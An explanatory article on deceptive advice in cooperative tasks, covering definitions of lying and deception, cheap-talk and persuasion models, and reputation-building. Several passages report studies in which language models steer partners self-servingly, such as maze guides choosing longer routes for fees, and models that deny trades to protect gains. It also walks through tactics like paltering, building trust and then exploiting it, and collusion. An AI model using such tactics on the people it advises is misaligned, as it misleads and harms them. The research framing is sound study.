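# Deceptive advice in cooperative tasks: how a trusted partner can steer an agent toward harm

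## What deceptive advice is and when it can occur

Deceptive advice is advice that leaves its recipient with a less accurate picture of the world than the adviser could have given. It matters most in cooperative work, where one party knows more than the other and both say they want the same result. The adviser knows more and sends a report or recommendation, and the advisee receives it and acts. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, call them the sender and the receiver.

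Suppose a traveller is walking through unfamiliar hills to a town and can see only as far as the next junction. A guide who has the whole map recommends a path at each junction. The traveller does not know that an innkeeper in another valley pays the guide for every customer who arrives.

At the junction where the left path leads to the town and the right path to the inn, the guide can get the traveller to turn right in several ways. The crudest is to lie, for example by saying that the bridge on the left has collapsed when the guide knows it stands. A true but selective statement may also work, such as mentioning that the right path is wider and drier but not where it goes. The guide can also slant an estimate, putting the chance of a flood on the left at one in two while believing it is one in ten. Finally, the guide can build trust by giving correct directions at nine junctions, then make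 the harmful recommendation at the tenth, when the traveller has stopped asking questions. That recommendation still has to be false, selective or slanted in itself.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built a close counterpart for language models. A model acting as the guide sees the whole maze and recommends moves to an explorer who sees only a local view. The guide earns a fee for each instruction, so it earns more from a longer route. No prompt told the models to deceive, but all four sometimes recommended moves off the shortest path.

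### Lying, deceiving and doing damage

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguished three concepts that people conflate in ordinary speech. One is the lie, a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Identifying a lie requires knowing only the accepted meaning of the words and what the speaker believes, not the speaker's motive or the listener's reaction.

Deception concerns the beliefs that a message produces. A message is deceptive if the adviser could have sent another that would have left the advisee closer to the truth. Sobel makes "closer" exact. Call the message sent *m* and the alternative *n*, where *n* would leave the advisee giving the truth at least some probability. Then *m* is deceptive if, for some *p* below 1,

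belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (a belief that rules out the truth).

Suppose the bridge is standing, and the traveller would be 80 per cent sure of this if the guide said so plainly. Instead, the guide says only that somebody crossed it last spring. This is true, but it leaves the traveller only 40 per cent sure that the bridge is standing. That belief is an equal mixture of the one the plain statement would have produced and certainty that the bridge is down. So *p* is one half, and the remark is deceptive even though it is true.

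The guide has deceived the traveller however sure the traveller was at the start. This holds even for someone who began at 20 per cent and so learned something from the remark. Sobel considered measuring deception against the advisee's starting belief but rejected the idea, partly because a message that changed no beliefs could then count as deceptive. The resulting standard is strict. A guide who leaves out details for brevity might count as deceptive, and Sobel concedes that the definition may include too much.

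Damage is therefore defined separately from deception. A message is damaging if another available message would have led the advisee to a better decision. A doctor who conceals a hopeless diagnosis deceives the patient but may do no damage in this sense. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, by contrast, make harm part of the definition of deception, so a practice is deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer.

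Lying and deceiving can each occur without the other. Letters of recommendation overstate their subjects' abilities, but if every reader allows for this, the lies deceive nobody. This is usually called puffery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of deception without a lie. Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

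In *Deceived while Rational?*, Crawford (2019) describes a case from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which a true message misled its receiver. Screening messages for falsehood would not have protected him. General Kongming lay in ambush along the Huarong Road and lit campfires there, in effect announcing his true position. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, took the fires for a bluff, chose that road and ran into the ambush.

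It is harder to say whether a slanted estimate is a lie. A forecaster who announces a 5 per cent chance of rain when her information puts it at 95 per cent seems to be lying, but one dry day can't show whether her forecast was right, and Sobel is unsure whether to call it a lie. The announcement is still deceptive if the honest figure would have left listeners better informed.

### Error, intent and manipulation

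A guide with an out-of-date map may send a traveller into the wrong valley. This is an honest error, because the guide reported what the map showed and had no more accurate information.

Philosophers disagree about whether that guide has deceived anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, the traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In 1977, the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan dropped the requirement of intention, so that a person can deceive by accident. Philosophers who keep the requirement use "mislead" for causing a false belief either on purpose or by accident. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but the formal test mentions only beliefs and available messages, so one can apply it without determining the speaker's motive.

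The dispute matters in practice for AI systems because their motives are hard to establish. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines a system as deceptive if its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, regardless of its intentions or internal workings. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) grants that an earlier definition of this kind is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a system produced a misleading output. Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that flips two coins. The first determines whether it prints that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second whether it prints that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program prints that it will make the trade and not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the second coin flip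 does not depend on the first or on anything the user might come to believe.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must know the truth. Merrill and Srivastava's rule for the maze is loose by that standard, because they count any recommendation off the shortest path as deceptive, even one from a model that misread the maze.

One can also define intention by behaviour, as Ward and colleagues do in work that *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one course over another. Suppose the traveller were certain to end up at the inn whatever the guide said. If the guide would then have been just as willing to describe the left path accurately, the purpose of the false report was to get the traveller to the inn. Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a model that trades shares. Denying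 a trade that took place protects the model's gains, but confessing to a trade that never happened does not. If the model favours only the falsehoods that protect its gains, that is evidence of something more than inaccuracy.

Whether an adviser is mistaken or hostile affects how well its past record predicts its future advice. A mistaken adviser errs wherever its information is out of date, so a good record on ordinary decisions is a fair predictor of its future errors. A hostile adviser gives bad advice where it benefits from doing so, which may be only on the one decision that matters, so the same record is a poor predictor of when it will mislead the advisee.

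Manipulation is broader than deception and has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Deception is then a special case of trickery in which the trick causes a faulty belief. Other tricks cause an unwarranted emotion or draw attention to the wrong thing. A guide who nags a traveller until they give in manipulates by pressure without hiding anything. Making the traveller doubt their own sense of direction is particularly useful to a deceptive guide because it removes an independent check on the guide's advice.

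Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define an act as honest to the extent that it gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of their shared activity. On their account, a guide who voices only sincere beliefs can still be dishonest by telling the traveller less than the conversation calls for. They also accept that an honest act can serve a dishonest end, and the guide's nine good directions fit this description.

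### What makes deceptive advice possible

Deceptive advice can do harm only if the adviser knows something the advisee does not, their interests differ at least some of the time, the advisee cannot check the advice before acting on it, and the advice can change what the advisee does. Sobel shows that deception in equilibrium never harms the advisee when both parties want exactly the same outcome.

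Checking a report protects the receiver only when the cost of checking is low enough. Sobel discusses a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász in which the receiver can pay to audit a favourable report. Receivers with low auditing costs audit and act correctly. Those with high costs act on an average of what the report might mean, so false reports go undetected. Deception also requires the receiver to be influenced by messages. Nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores every message, because no other message would have left that receiver better informed.

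A cooperative task tends to meet all of these conditions. People divide work so that one party can know what the other does not. This saves effort only if each acts on what the other reports, and checking every report would often mean redoing the partner's work.

An adviser and an advisee usually share some interests but not all. Crawford gives the example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst during the technology-share boom. Blodget and his readers both wanted investors to hold good shares and sell bad ones, other things equal. But Merrill Lynch was also seeking banking business from companies he rated, which gave him a reason to want investors to hold more than a well-informed investor would. Between 1999 and 2001 he never gave an internet share either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale. An adviser's bias is the gap between the action the adviser wants and the action that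 is best for the advisee.

A receiver listens to an adviser because their interests partly overlap. Crawford notes that when interests are directly opposed, a rational receiver ignores costless messages, since any information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender. On this analysis, Cao Cao's mistake was to read anything into the campfires at all. A partner with a small bias is worth listening to, and so has a chance to deceive that an open enemy lacks.

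*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mixture in a personal AI assistant that manages someone's calendar and email. The assistant may select what it presents in order to steer its user. The people it negotiates with may also deceive the assistant by misstating their constraints to get convenient arrangements.

### The cost of refusing advice

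Ignoring all advice fully protects against deceptive advice, but it is usually a bad policy. Suppose the traveller faces ten junctions with two paths each and can only guess without advice. A wrong turn does harm *c* at each of nine ordinary junctions and harm *K* at the critical one. Guessing has an expected harm of 4.5*c* + 0.5*K*. Following a guide who is certain to mislead only at the critical junction results in harm *K*, so following is better unless *K* exceeds 9*c*. If there is only an even chance that the guide is hostile, following results in harm 0.5*K* on average, which is better than guessing however large *K* is. The comparison changes if the traveller can recognise the critical junction in advance and stop there.

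Sobel reaches a similar general conclusion for the standard model in which messages are free to send. Before any message arrives, receivers prefer getting informative messages, even though some will harm them, to ignoring all messages.

Checking everything is wasteful too. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on, test or help a fallible partner. The rules specified every cost, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 but would have reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no test was worth its cost. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so this excess testing is avoidable. An advisee needs vigilance, the ability to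 use good advice and reject harmful advice from the same kind of source.

### Hidden types, equilibrium and Bayes' rule

Game theory treats the traveller's problem as a game with hidden types, where a type is a kind of adviser, in the simplest case honest or hostile. The guide knows its own type, but the traveller can only assign a probability to each. Each party follows a strategy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The strategies form an equilibrium if neither party could gain by changing only its own strategy. With hidden types, an equilibrium also requires the traveller's beliefs to follow from the guide's strategy by Bayes' rule, which turns a probability held before seeing evidence (the prior) into one that accounts for the evidence (the posterior).

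Suppose half of all guides are honest. Honest guides always recommend the right path at the first junction, and hostile guides do so half the time. The traveller follows the first recommendation and it proves good. The chance of meeting an honest guide and getting good advice was 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The chance of meeting a hostile guide and getting good advice was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The posterior probability that this guide is honest is therefore

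0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

The guide's reputation is the traveller's current probability that the guide is honest, given the record, which here is 2/3. A second good recommendation would raise it to 4/5 on the same assumptions. The traveller has reasoned correctly, but a third of travellers in this position are following a hostile guide whom they now trust more than they did at the start.

Now suppose hostile guides always give good advice at the first junction. The posterior is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, the same as the prior, and eight more good recommendations don't change it if hostile guides keep giving good advice as often as honest ones. Good advice is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a hostile guide would have been less likely than an honest one to give it.

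To get this right, the traveller has to know how hostile guides behave, and equilibrium analysis assumes such knowledge. According to Crawford, assuming that players' beliefs about one another are consistent is far stronger than assuming that each player is rational. Sobel works through a model by Ettinger and Jehiel in which the consistency assumption fails. One player is equally likely to be simple or cunning, and both types make the same opening move, so the move reveals nothing about the player's type. The opponent cannot distinguish the cunning type's opening moves from its later ones and supposes that it opens this way only half the time. After seeing the move, the opponent therefore puts the probability that the player is simple at two-thirds, when it is actually one half, and the cunning player benefits from this error in the next round.

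## Theory of a single piece of advice

A single piece of advice is the simplest case to analyse. The advisee has no record to consult and no later round in which to punish a bad adviser. Economists call the advice cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, the advisee cannot check it when it arrives, and it does not commit the adviser to anything.

Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm wants to give her a demanding job only if her ability is high. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can take her word. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

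Most advisers with a bias, like the share analyst Henry Blodget, fall somewhere between these cases.

### How a known bias makes advice vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this middle case. Suppose an investor is deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund. An analyst knows the best share, *ω*, but she knows only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She hears the analyst's message and invests a share *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *ω*)², so she wants to match *ω* exactly. The analyst's loss is (*a* − *ω* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, which they both know. If *b* is 0.12 and the best share is 40 per cent, the analyst would like her to invest 52 per cent.

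Exact reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the investor acts on whatever number she hears, the analyst does better by reporting 52 than the true 40. If she expects this and subtracts 12, he reports 64. Whatever fixed amount she subtracts, he exaggerates by more.

Farrell and Rabin point out that the analyst may still be able to communicate something if his messages can be imprecise. If the investor distinguishes only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration open to the analyst may push her further than he wants.

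Suppose there are two messages, "weak" for values of *ω* below some boundary *t* and "strong" for values above it. On hearing "weak", the investor does best to choose the midpoint of the lower interval, *t*/2. On hearing "strong", she chooses (1 + *t*)/2. When *ω* is exactly *t*, the analyst must be indifferent between the two messages, or he would want to misreport values close to the boundary. His preferred share there, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

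*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.12, the boundary is 0.26, and the intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The investor puts in 13 per cent after "weak" and 63 per cent after "strong". If the best share is 20 per cent, the analyst would like 32 per cent. That is closer to 13 than to 63, so he truthfully says "weak", even though she invests less than either of them would choose with full information.

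The same reasoning works for any number of messages. Let *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ be three successive boundaries. The analyst must be indifferent at *t*₂, and the investor always chooses midpoints, so

*t*₂ + *b* = (*t*₁ + 2*t*₂ + *t*₃)/4, which rearranges to *t*₃ − *t*₂ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, an analyst at the boundary would prefer the higher message, because he is biased upward. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint until he no longer prefers it. The lowest intervals are therefore the shortest, so the analyst's advice is most precise when it goes against his bias.

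The intervals must also fit between 0 and 1. If there are *N* of them and the first has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *ℓ* has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is

*N* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *b* = 0.12 the expression inside them is about 1.6, so *N* is 2. Two intervals are possible only if *b* is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12.

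*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the intervals and expected losses for several biases. The square root of the investor's expected loss is her typical error in percentage points of her savings.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Investor's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 rising to 0.263 | 6 points |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 11 points |
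| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 16 points |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 19 points |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 29 points |

In the last row the investor ignores the analyst and puts in half her savings. Since nothing he says affects her, he may as well say the same thing every time or talk at random, which justifies ignoring him. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists at every level of bias, including zero, alongside any more informative equilibria. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when two people share a language and an interest. In practice, they argue, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Both parties also have a reason to avoid babbling, since Crawford and Sobel proved under fairly general assumptions that, before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

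Vagueness hurts the analyst as well as the investor. She invests half her savings on average in every equilibrium, so his bias never raises the average. With *b* = 0.12 his expected loss is 0.0496, but it would be only 0.0144 if he could bind himself to report exactly. A credulous investor would also do better than a sophisticated one here. If she simply acted on the analyst's number, he would add 12 points to the truth, and she would never be off by more than 12, compared with a typical error of 19. But an investor who sees this coming will subtract the 12, and the exaggeration starts again. (The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues put in the analyst's position mostly just announced the true value plus their bias.)

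Sobel notes that one can read every equilibrium of this model as honest but incomplete. "Strong" can mean "above 26 per cent", which is true whenever the analyst says it. The message is also not deceptive under Sobel's test, because the only other message would lead the investor to a belief that rules out the truth. A bias that the advisee knows about therefore leaves her with less information but does not deceive her. The problem is different when the partner's aim is secret, because the advisee does not know *b*. A 2025 game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare mentions that others have studied this extension, but its own derivation assumes that the bias is common knowledge.

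### Signals that cost something

If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she needs something more convincing than her word. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence proposed that education can be convincing evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a set of lecture slides (Koessler, 2008), gives a numerical example. An able worker produces 3 and a less able one produces 1, and employers pay whatever they expect a worker to produce. Schooling costs the able worker 1 and the less able worker 3, because the less able worker finds studying harder.

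Suppose employers pay 3 to workers with schooling and 1 to those without, and schooling costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. The able worker enrols, because 3 − 1 = 2 is better than 1. The less able worker would get 3 − 3 = 0 and stays out. The degree is a credible signal of ability because it costs the less able worker more. If schooling cost both workers 1, both would enrol and employers could not tell them apart. The signal may also be wasteful. If half of all workers were able and schooling did not exist, employers would pay everyone 2. With schooling, the able worker is no better off and the less able worker is worse off by 1.

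The biologist Amotz Zahavi later made a similar argument about animals, which he called the handicap principle. The chapter *Cheap Talk* in Brian Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* gives the example of an antelope that leaps high into the air, apparently wasting energy. The leap can be a reliable sign of speed if a slow antelope could not leap this way and still escape a predator.

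Ordinary advice has no such cost difference, because a guide paid by an innkeeper can say "take the right-hand path" as easily as an honest guide can. The traveller could create a difference by asking for a deposit that the guide forfeits if the path leads to the inn. This would work only if the deposit exceeded the innkeeper's payment and the traveller could later prove where the path went.

Another remedy is to rule out false statements but allow silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981 and found that the advisee does much better. Suppose the analyst must tell the truth but may be as vague as he likes, and the investor responds to any vague statement by assuming the lowest share consistent with it. If the best share is 40 per cent and he says "at least 26", she invests only 26 per cent, whereas she invests 40 if he says "exactly 40". Since he wants her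 to invest more, he discloses the exact figure. This works only if the investor knows which way he is biased and that he has the information. If analysts sometimes don't know the best share, one who knows it is low can pretend not to know.

Most real advice falls between the case where advisers can lie without consequence and the case where they cannot lie at all. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik studies advisers who can lie but for whom lying has drawbacks, such as a guilty conscience or a risk of punishment. These advisers inflate their claims, and advisees who understand this discount those claims.

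### Promises to cooperate

A partner may also say what it plans to do, for example by promising to work toward a shared goal. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such a statement. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests.

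The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate can pass the first test and fail the second. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, choose separately between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag.

If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, hunting stag is her best choice, since 9 beats 8. But even if she has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because this raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. Artemis would therefore make the same promise whatever she planned. In Aumann's words, which Charness (2000) quotes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Calliope has reason to be careful, because hunting stag gives her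 a higher expected payoff only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will do the same.

Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's argument has force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. They compared the hunters' situation with that of two firms that agree to restrict output. Each firm wants the other to cut production whether or not it intends to do so itself, so an invitation to restrict output fails Aumann's test. Yet competition law discourages such conversations, and experimental evidence broadly supports the concern behind the law.

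If Artemis decides what to hunt after speaking and expects Calliope to believe her, she has good reason to keep her word, and the promise can lead both to cooperate. If she had already decided to hunt rabbits, Aumann's objection applies in full. A hostile adviser is worse still for the advisee, because keeping its promise may never be its best option. In that case its promise fails both tests, even though it sounds the same as a sincere one.

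### Steering without a false statement

An adviser who cannot lie may still control what the advisee learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Before any investigation, that probability is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

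With no investigation the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one the judge convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a test that is deliberately imprecise. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. Suppose the test incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the remaining 40. An incriminating result then means a probability of guilt of

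30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

No other test could produce more convictions before this judge. By Bayes' rule, the judge's posterior probabilities of guilt must average to the prior of 0.3 across all defendants. The judge convicts only when the probability is at least 0.5, so at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 per cent of cases can end in conviction. The judge gains nothing from the evidence, because following the test gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as acquitting everyone. But the test changes the errors from acquitting 30 guilty defendants to convicting 30 innocent ones.

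The prosecutor's advantage comes from committing to a policy before learning the facts. A prosecutor who already knew who was guilty and could say anything would accuse everyone, and the judge would stop listening. Hasani Balyani and colleagues distinguish this kind of persuasion from cheap talk, in which the adviser learns the facts first and then says whatever suits it. They consider cheap talk the better model for language models that give advice, since these systems have usually seen the relevant information and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. The prosecutor's method fits better when an adviser decides which tests to run or which records to collect and then has to hand over whatever it finds.

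### Whether a rational advisee can be deceived

The judge in this example reasons correctly but still convicts 30 innocent people. Whether that is deception depends on whether one looks at a single case or the average.

Sobel's answer is that an advisee can hold accurate beliefs about the adviser's strategy and still be deceived in a particular case. Suppose, for example, that a poker player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always bets with a strong one, and bluffs with a third of the weak ones. An opponent who knows these rates and sees a bet puts the probability of a strong hand at 3/4. When the player is bluffing, this belief is further from the truth than the one the opponent would have formed after a check (declining to bet), since the player checks only with weak hands. The bluff is therefore deceptive by Sobel's definition, even though the opponent's estimate is correct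 across all bets. By the same definition, the prosecutor's 30 false incriminations would be deceptive if one counts a clearing result as an alternative the prosecutor could have produced.

Systematic deception is harder to explain. If an advisee understands how an adviser behaves, her belief after hearing a given message is correct on average. Crawford sees a serious gap in equilibrium theory because it does not explain why advisers keep lying in the direction that suits them or why advisees keep believing them.

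His main example is D-Day. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. The two sides' interests were almost directly opposed, and the fake army took few resources compared with what was at stake, so in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored it. Instead they put too much of their defence at Calais.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explained such cases by dropping the assumption that everyone is fully rational. In this model, some senders always tell the truth and others always lie, while some receivers always believe a message and others always assume the opposite. The remaining players are sophisticated, meaning that they know roughly how common each of these habits is and choose their best response to the mixture. A sophisticated sender lies when most receivers are believers, but misleads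 them by telling the truth when most are habitual sceptics.

In some of the main cases of Crawford's model, sophisticated players exploit the others and nobody fools them. In other cases, where sophisticated players are common enough, they randomise in a way that protects everyone, including the naive. An unsophisticated advisee may therefore be fairly safe among advisers who expect to meet shrewd people, but vulnerable to the same advisers elsewhere. Even a sophisticated receiver needs to know the proportions of each type of player.

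### What a second adviser adds

One defence against a biased adviser is to consult a second one. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two advisers who both know the facts and speak in turn, the second having heard the first. In this model, if both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. For example, an investor who has heard from an analyst who wants her to invest slightly too much gains nothing by also consulting one who wants her to invest even more.

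Krishna and Morgan found that when two advisers have opposite biases, consulting both is always better than relying on one, because each has a reason to correct the other's distortion. One round of advice still doesn't reveal everything, but letting the first adviser reply to the second leads to full disclosure under suitable conditions.

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Marco Battaglini showed that two advisers can be even more useful when the decision has more than one part. Suppose the investor must choose both how much to invest and for how long. One adviser earns a commission on the amount but shares her interests on the duration. The other profits from long commitments but shares her interests on the amount. She should ask the first adviser only about the duration and the second only about the amount. Neither can gain by lying about the question they are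 asked, however large their bias on the other one. The method also works when an adviser is biased about both amount and duration, as long as the two advisers' biases do not point in the same or exactly opposite directions. She then asks each adviser about the combination of amount and duration on which that adviser's interests match hers.

This arrangement requires the investor to know what each adviser wants, which a hostile adviser conceals. It also assumes that the advisers do not collude. If they do, each may agree to lie about the question on which they are impartial in return for the other doing the same.

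Collusion can even leave the advisee worse off than a single adviser would, because the advisee mistakes the advisers' agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose a traveller has no idea which of two paths is right and thinks any guide has an 80 per cent chance of recommending the right one. If two guides independently recommend the same path, the probability that it is right rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. If the second guide merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent. A traveller who does not know that the same innkeeper pays both guides will treat their recommendations as independent and use the higher figure.

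## Theory of repeated advice: earning trust and exploiting it

An adviser has a reason to tell the truth if he will need the advisee's trust later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how strong that reason is when the advisee is unsure of the adviser's motives. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the advisee wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They interact over several rounds, some more important than others, and after each round the advisee learns whether the advice was true. An adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable advice. But an enemy can also do this, and at some point he gains more by deceiving the advisee than by keeping the advisee's trust.

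During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured several radio cells of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) recount in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* that the Germans kept the radios running and sent Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false message at a key moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader managed to warn Moscow.

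### A two-round example

Suppose an investor must choose between two shares in each of two rounds. One share will rise and the other will fall, and without advice she thinks each is equally likely to rise. She gains or loses 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. Her adviser knows which share will rise. With probability 0.4 he is a friend, who always names the right one. Otherwise he is an enemy who secretly trades against her, so he gains whatever she loses.

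In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth in round one with probability 2/3, and if he does, he lies in round two. The investor always follows the first recommendation. If it proves good, she follows the second with probability 0.6 and buys the other share with probability 0.4. If it proves bad, she knows he is an enemy. In round two, he then names a share at random and she picks one at random.

To see that the investor cannot do better, note that the first recommendation is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, so she should follow it. If it proves good, the posterior probability that he is a friend is

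0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5.

A friend will now tell the truth and an enemy will lie, so the second recommendation is right half the time. The two shares are therefore equally good bets, and she loses nothing on average by following the advice 60 per cent of the time.

The enemy compares three plans:

| Enemy's plan | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | +1 | 0 | 1 |
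| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +2 | 1 |
| Tell the truth twice | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The first two plans pay the same, so he is willing to choose between them at random. A friend has no reason to lie in either round, because a lie would cost the investor money and, in round one, would also lose her trust.

Only a probability of 2/3 works here. If enemies told the truth more often, the posterior after a good first recommendation would fall below 0.5, so the investor would no longer rely on the second recommendation and enemies would gain nothing by waiting. If they told the truth less often, she would follow the second recommendation every time, and every enemy would want to wait.

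Out of 100 such investors, 40 have a friend as their adviser and 60 have an enemy. In round one, 20 of the enemies lie and the other 40 tell the truth. So 80 advisers reach the large decision with a perfect record, but half of them are enemies, which makes their advice no better than a coin toss. On average, an adviser is worth 0.6 to the investor, all of it from the small decision.

Raising the second stake to 100 would not make enemies more likely to wait. They would still tell the truth two-thirds of the time, but the investor would follow the second recommendation only 51 per cent of the time.

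The prior matters more. If 70 per cent of advisers were friends, the investor would follow the second recommendation even if no enemy had revealed himself in round one. Every enemy would therefore tell the truth in round one and take 10 from her in round two. She would be right to follow the advice, but she could not learn from a perfect record whether her adviser was a friend.

Ettinger and Jehiel analyse a version with twenty rounds, in which the fifth counts five or ten times as much as any other. The advisee chooses a number between 0 and 1 based on how likely she thinks each of two states is. The first lie again exposes the enemy, and his messages are worthless from then on. In equilibrium, he must be indifferent between all the rounds in which he might tell that lie. Unlike in the two-round example, giving the fifth round more weight should make more enemies wait until then to lie,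 because the advisee's belief now fully determines her choice and she no longer randomises.

However, enemies who tell the truth until the key round and then lie cannot outnumber friends. If they did, the advisee would expect a lie from any adviser with a clean record, and an enemy would do better by telling the truth. In the two-round example, there are 40 of each.

In these models, an adviser typically builds trust early and then exploits it, which leaves lasting distrust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find similar dynamics with a spy whose hostility is known. The spy waits a while before acting on its intelligence so that it seems ignorant, and the target becomes less guarded.

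### When honest advisers make mistakes

In Sobel's model a single lie exposes an enemy, because a friend's advice is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque dropped that assumption in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (1992). Their advisers have inside information about an asset, but the information is sometimes wrong, so a bad tip may be an honest mistake. This lets an opportunist manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding him out.

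Suppose friends give good tips 90 per cent of the time. Enemies have equally good information, but they pass it on truthfully only two times in three and otherwise reverse it, so their tips are good about 63 per cent of the time. An investor begins by thinking that her adviser is equally likely to be either. After one bad tip, the probability that he is a friend is

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 0.21.

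Four good tips in a row raise the agent's estimate of the probability that her adviser is a friend to 0.53, and an enemy can then deceive her again. If friends never made mistakes, the first bad tip would have reduced this estimate to zero permanently.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) uses a similar model to calculate how often a biased adviser tells the truth at different levels of reputation. If the next decision matters much more to the adviser than the present one, he tells the truth most often when his reputation is middling. When his reputation is very low or very high, one more report hardly changes what the advisee thinks of him, so he lies most of the time. A long record of good advice can therefore make an adviser more willing to lie, because a lie that would ruin a newcomer's reputation does little damage to his.

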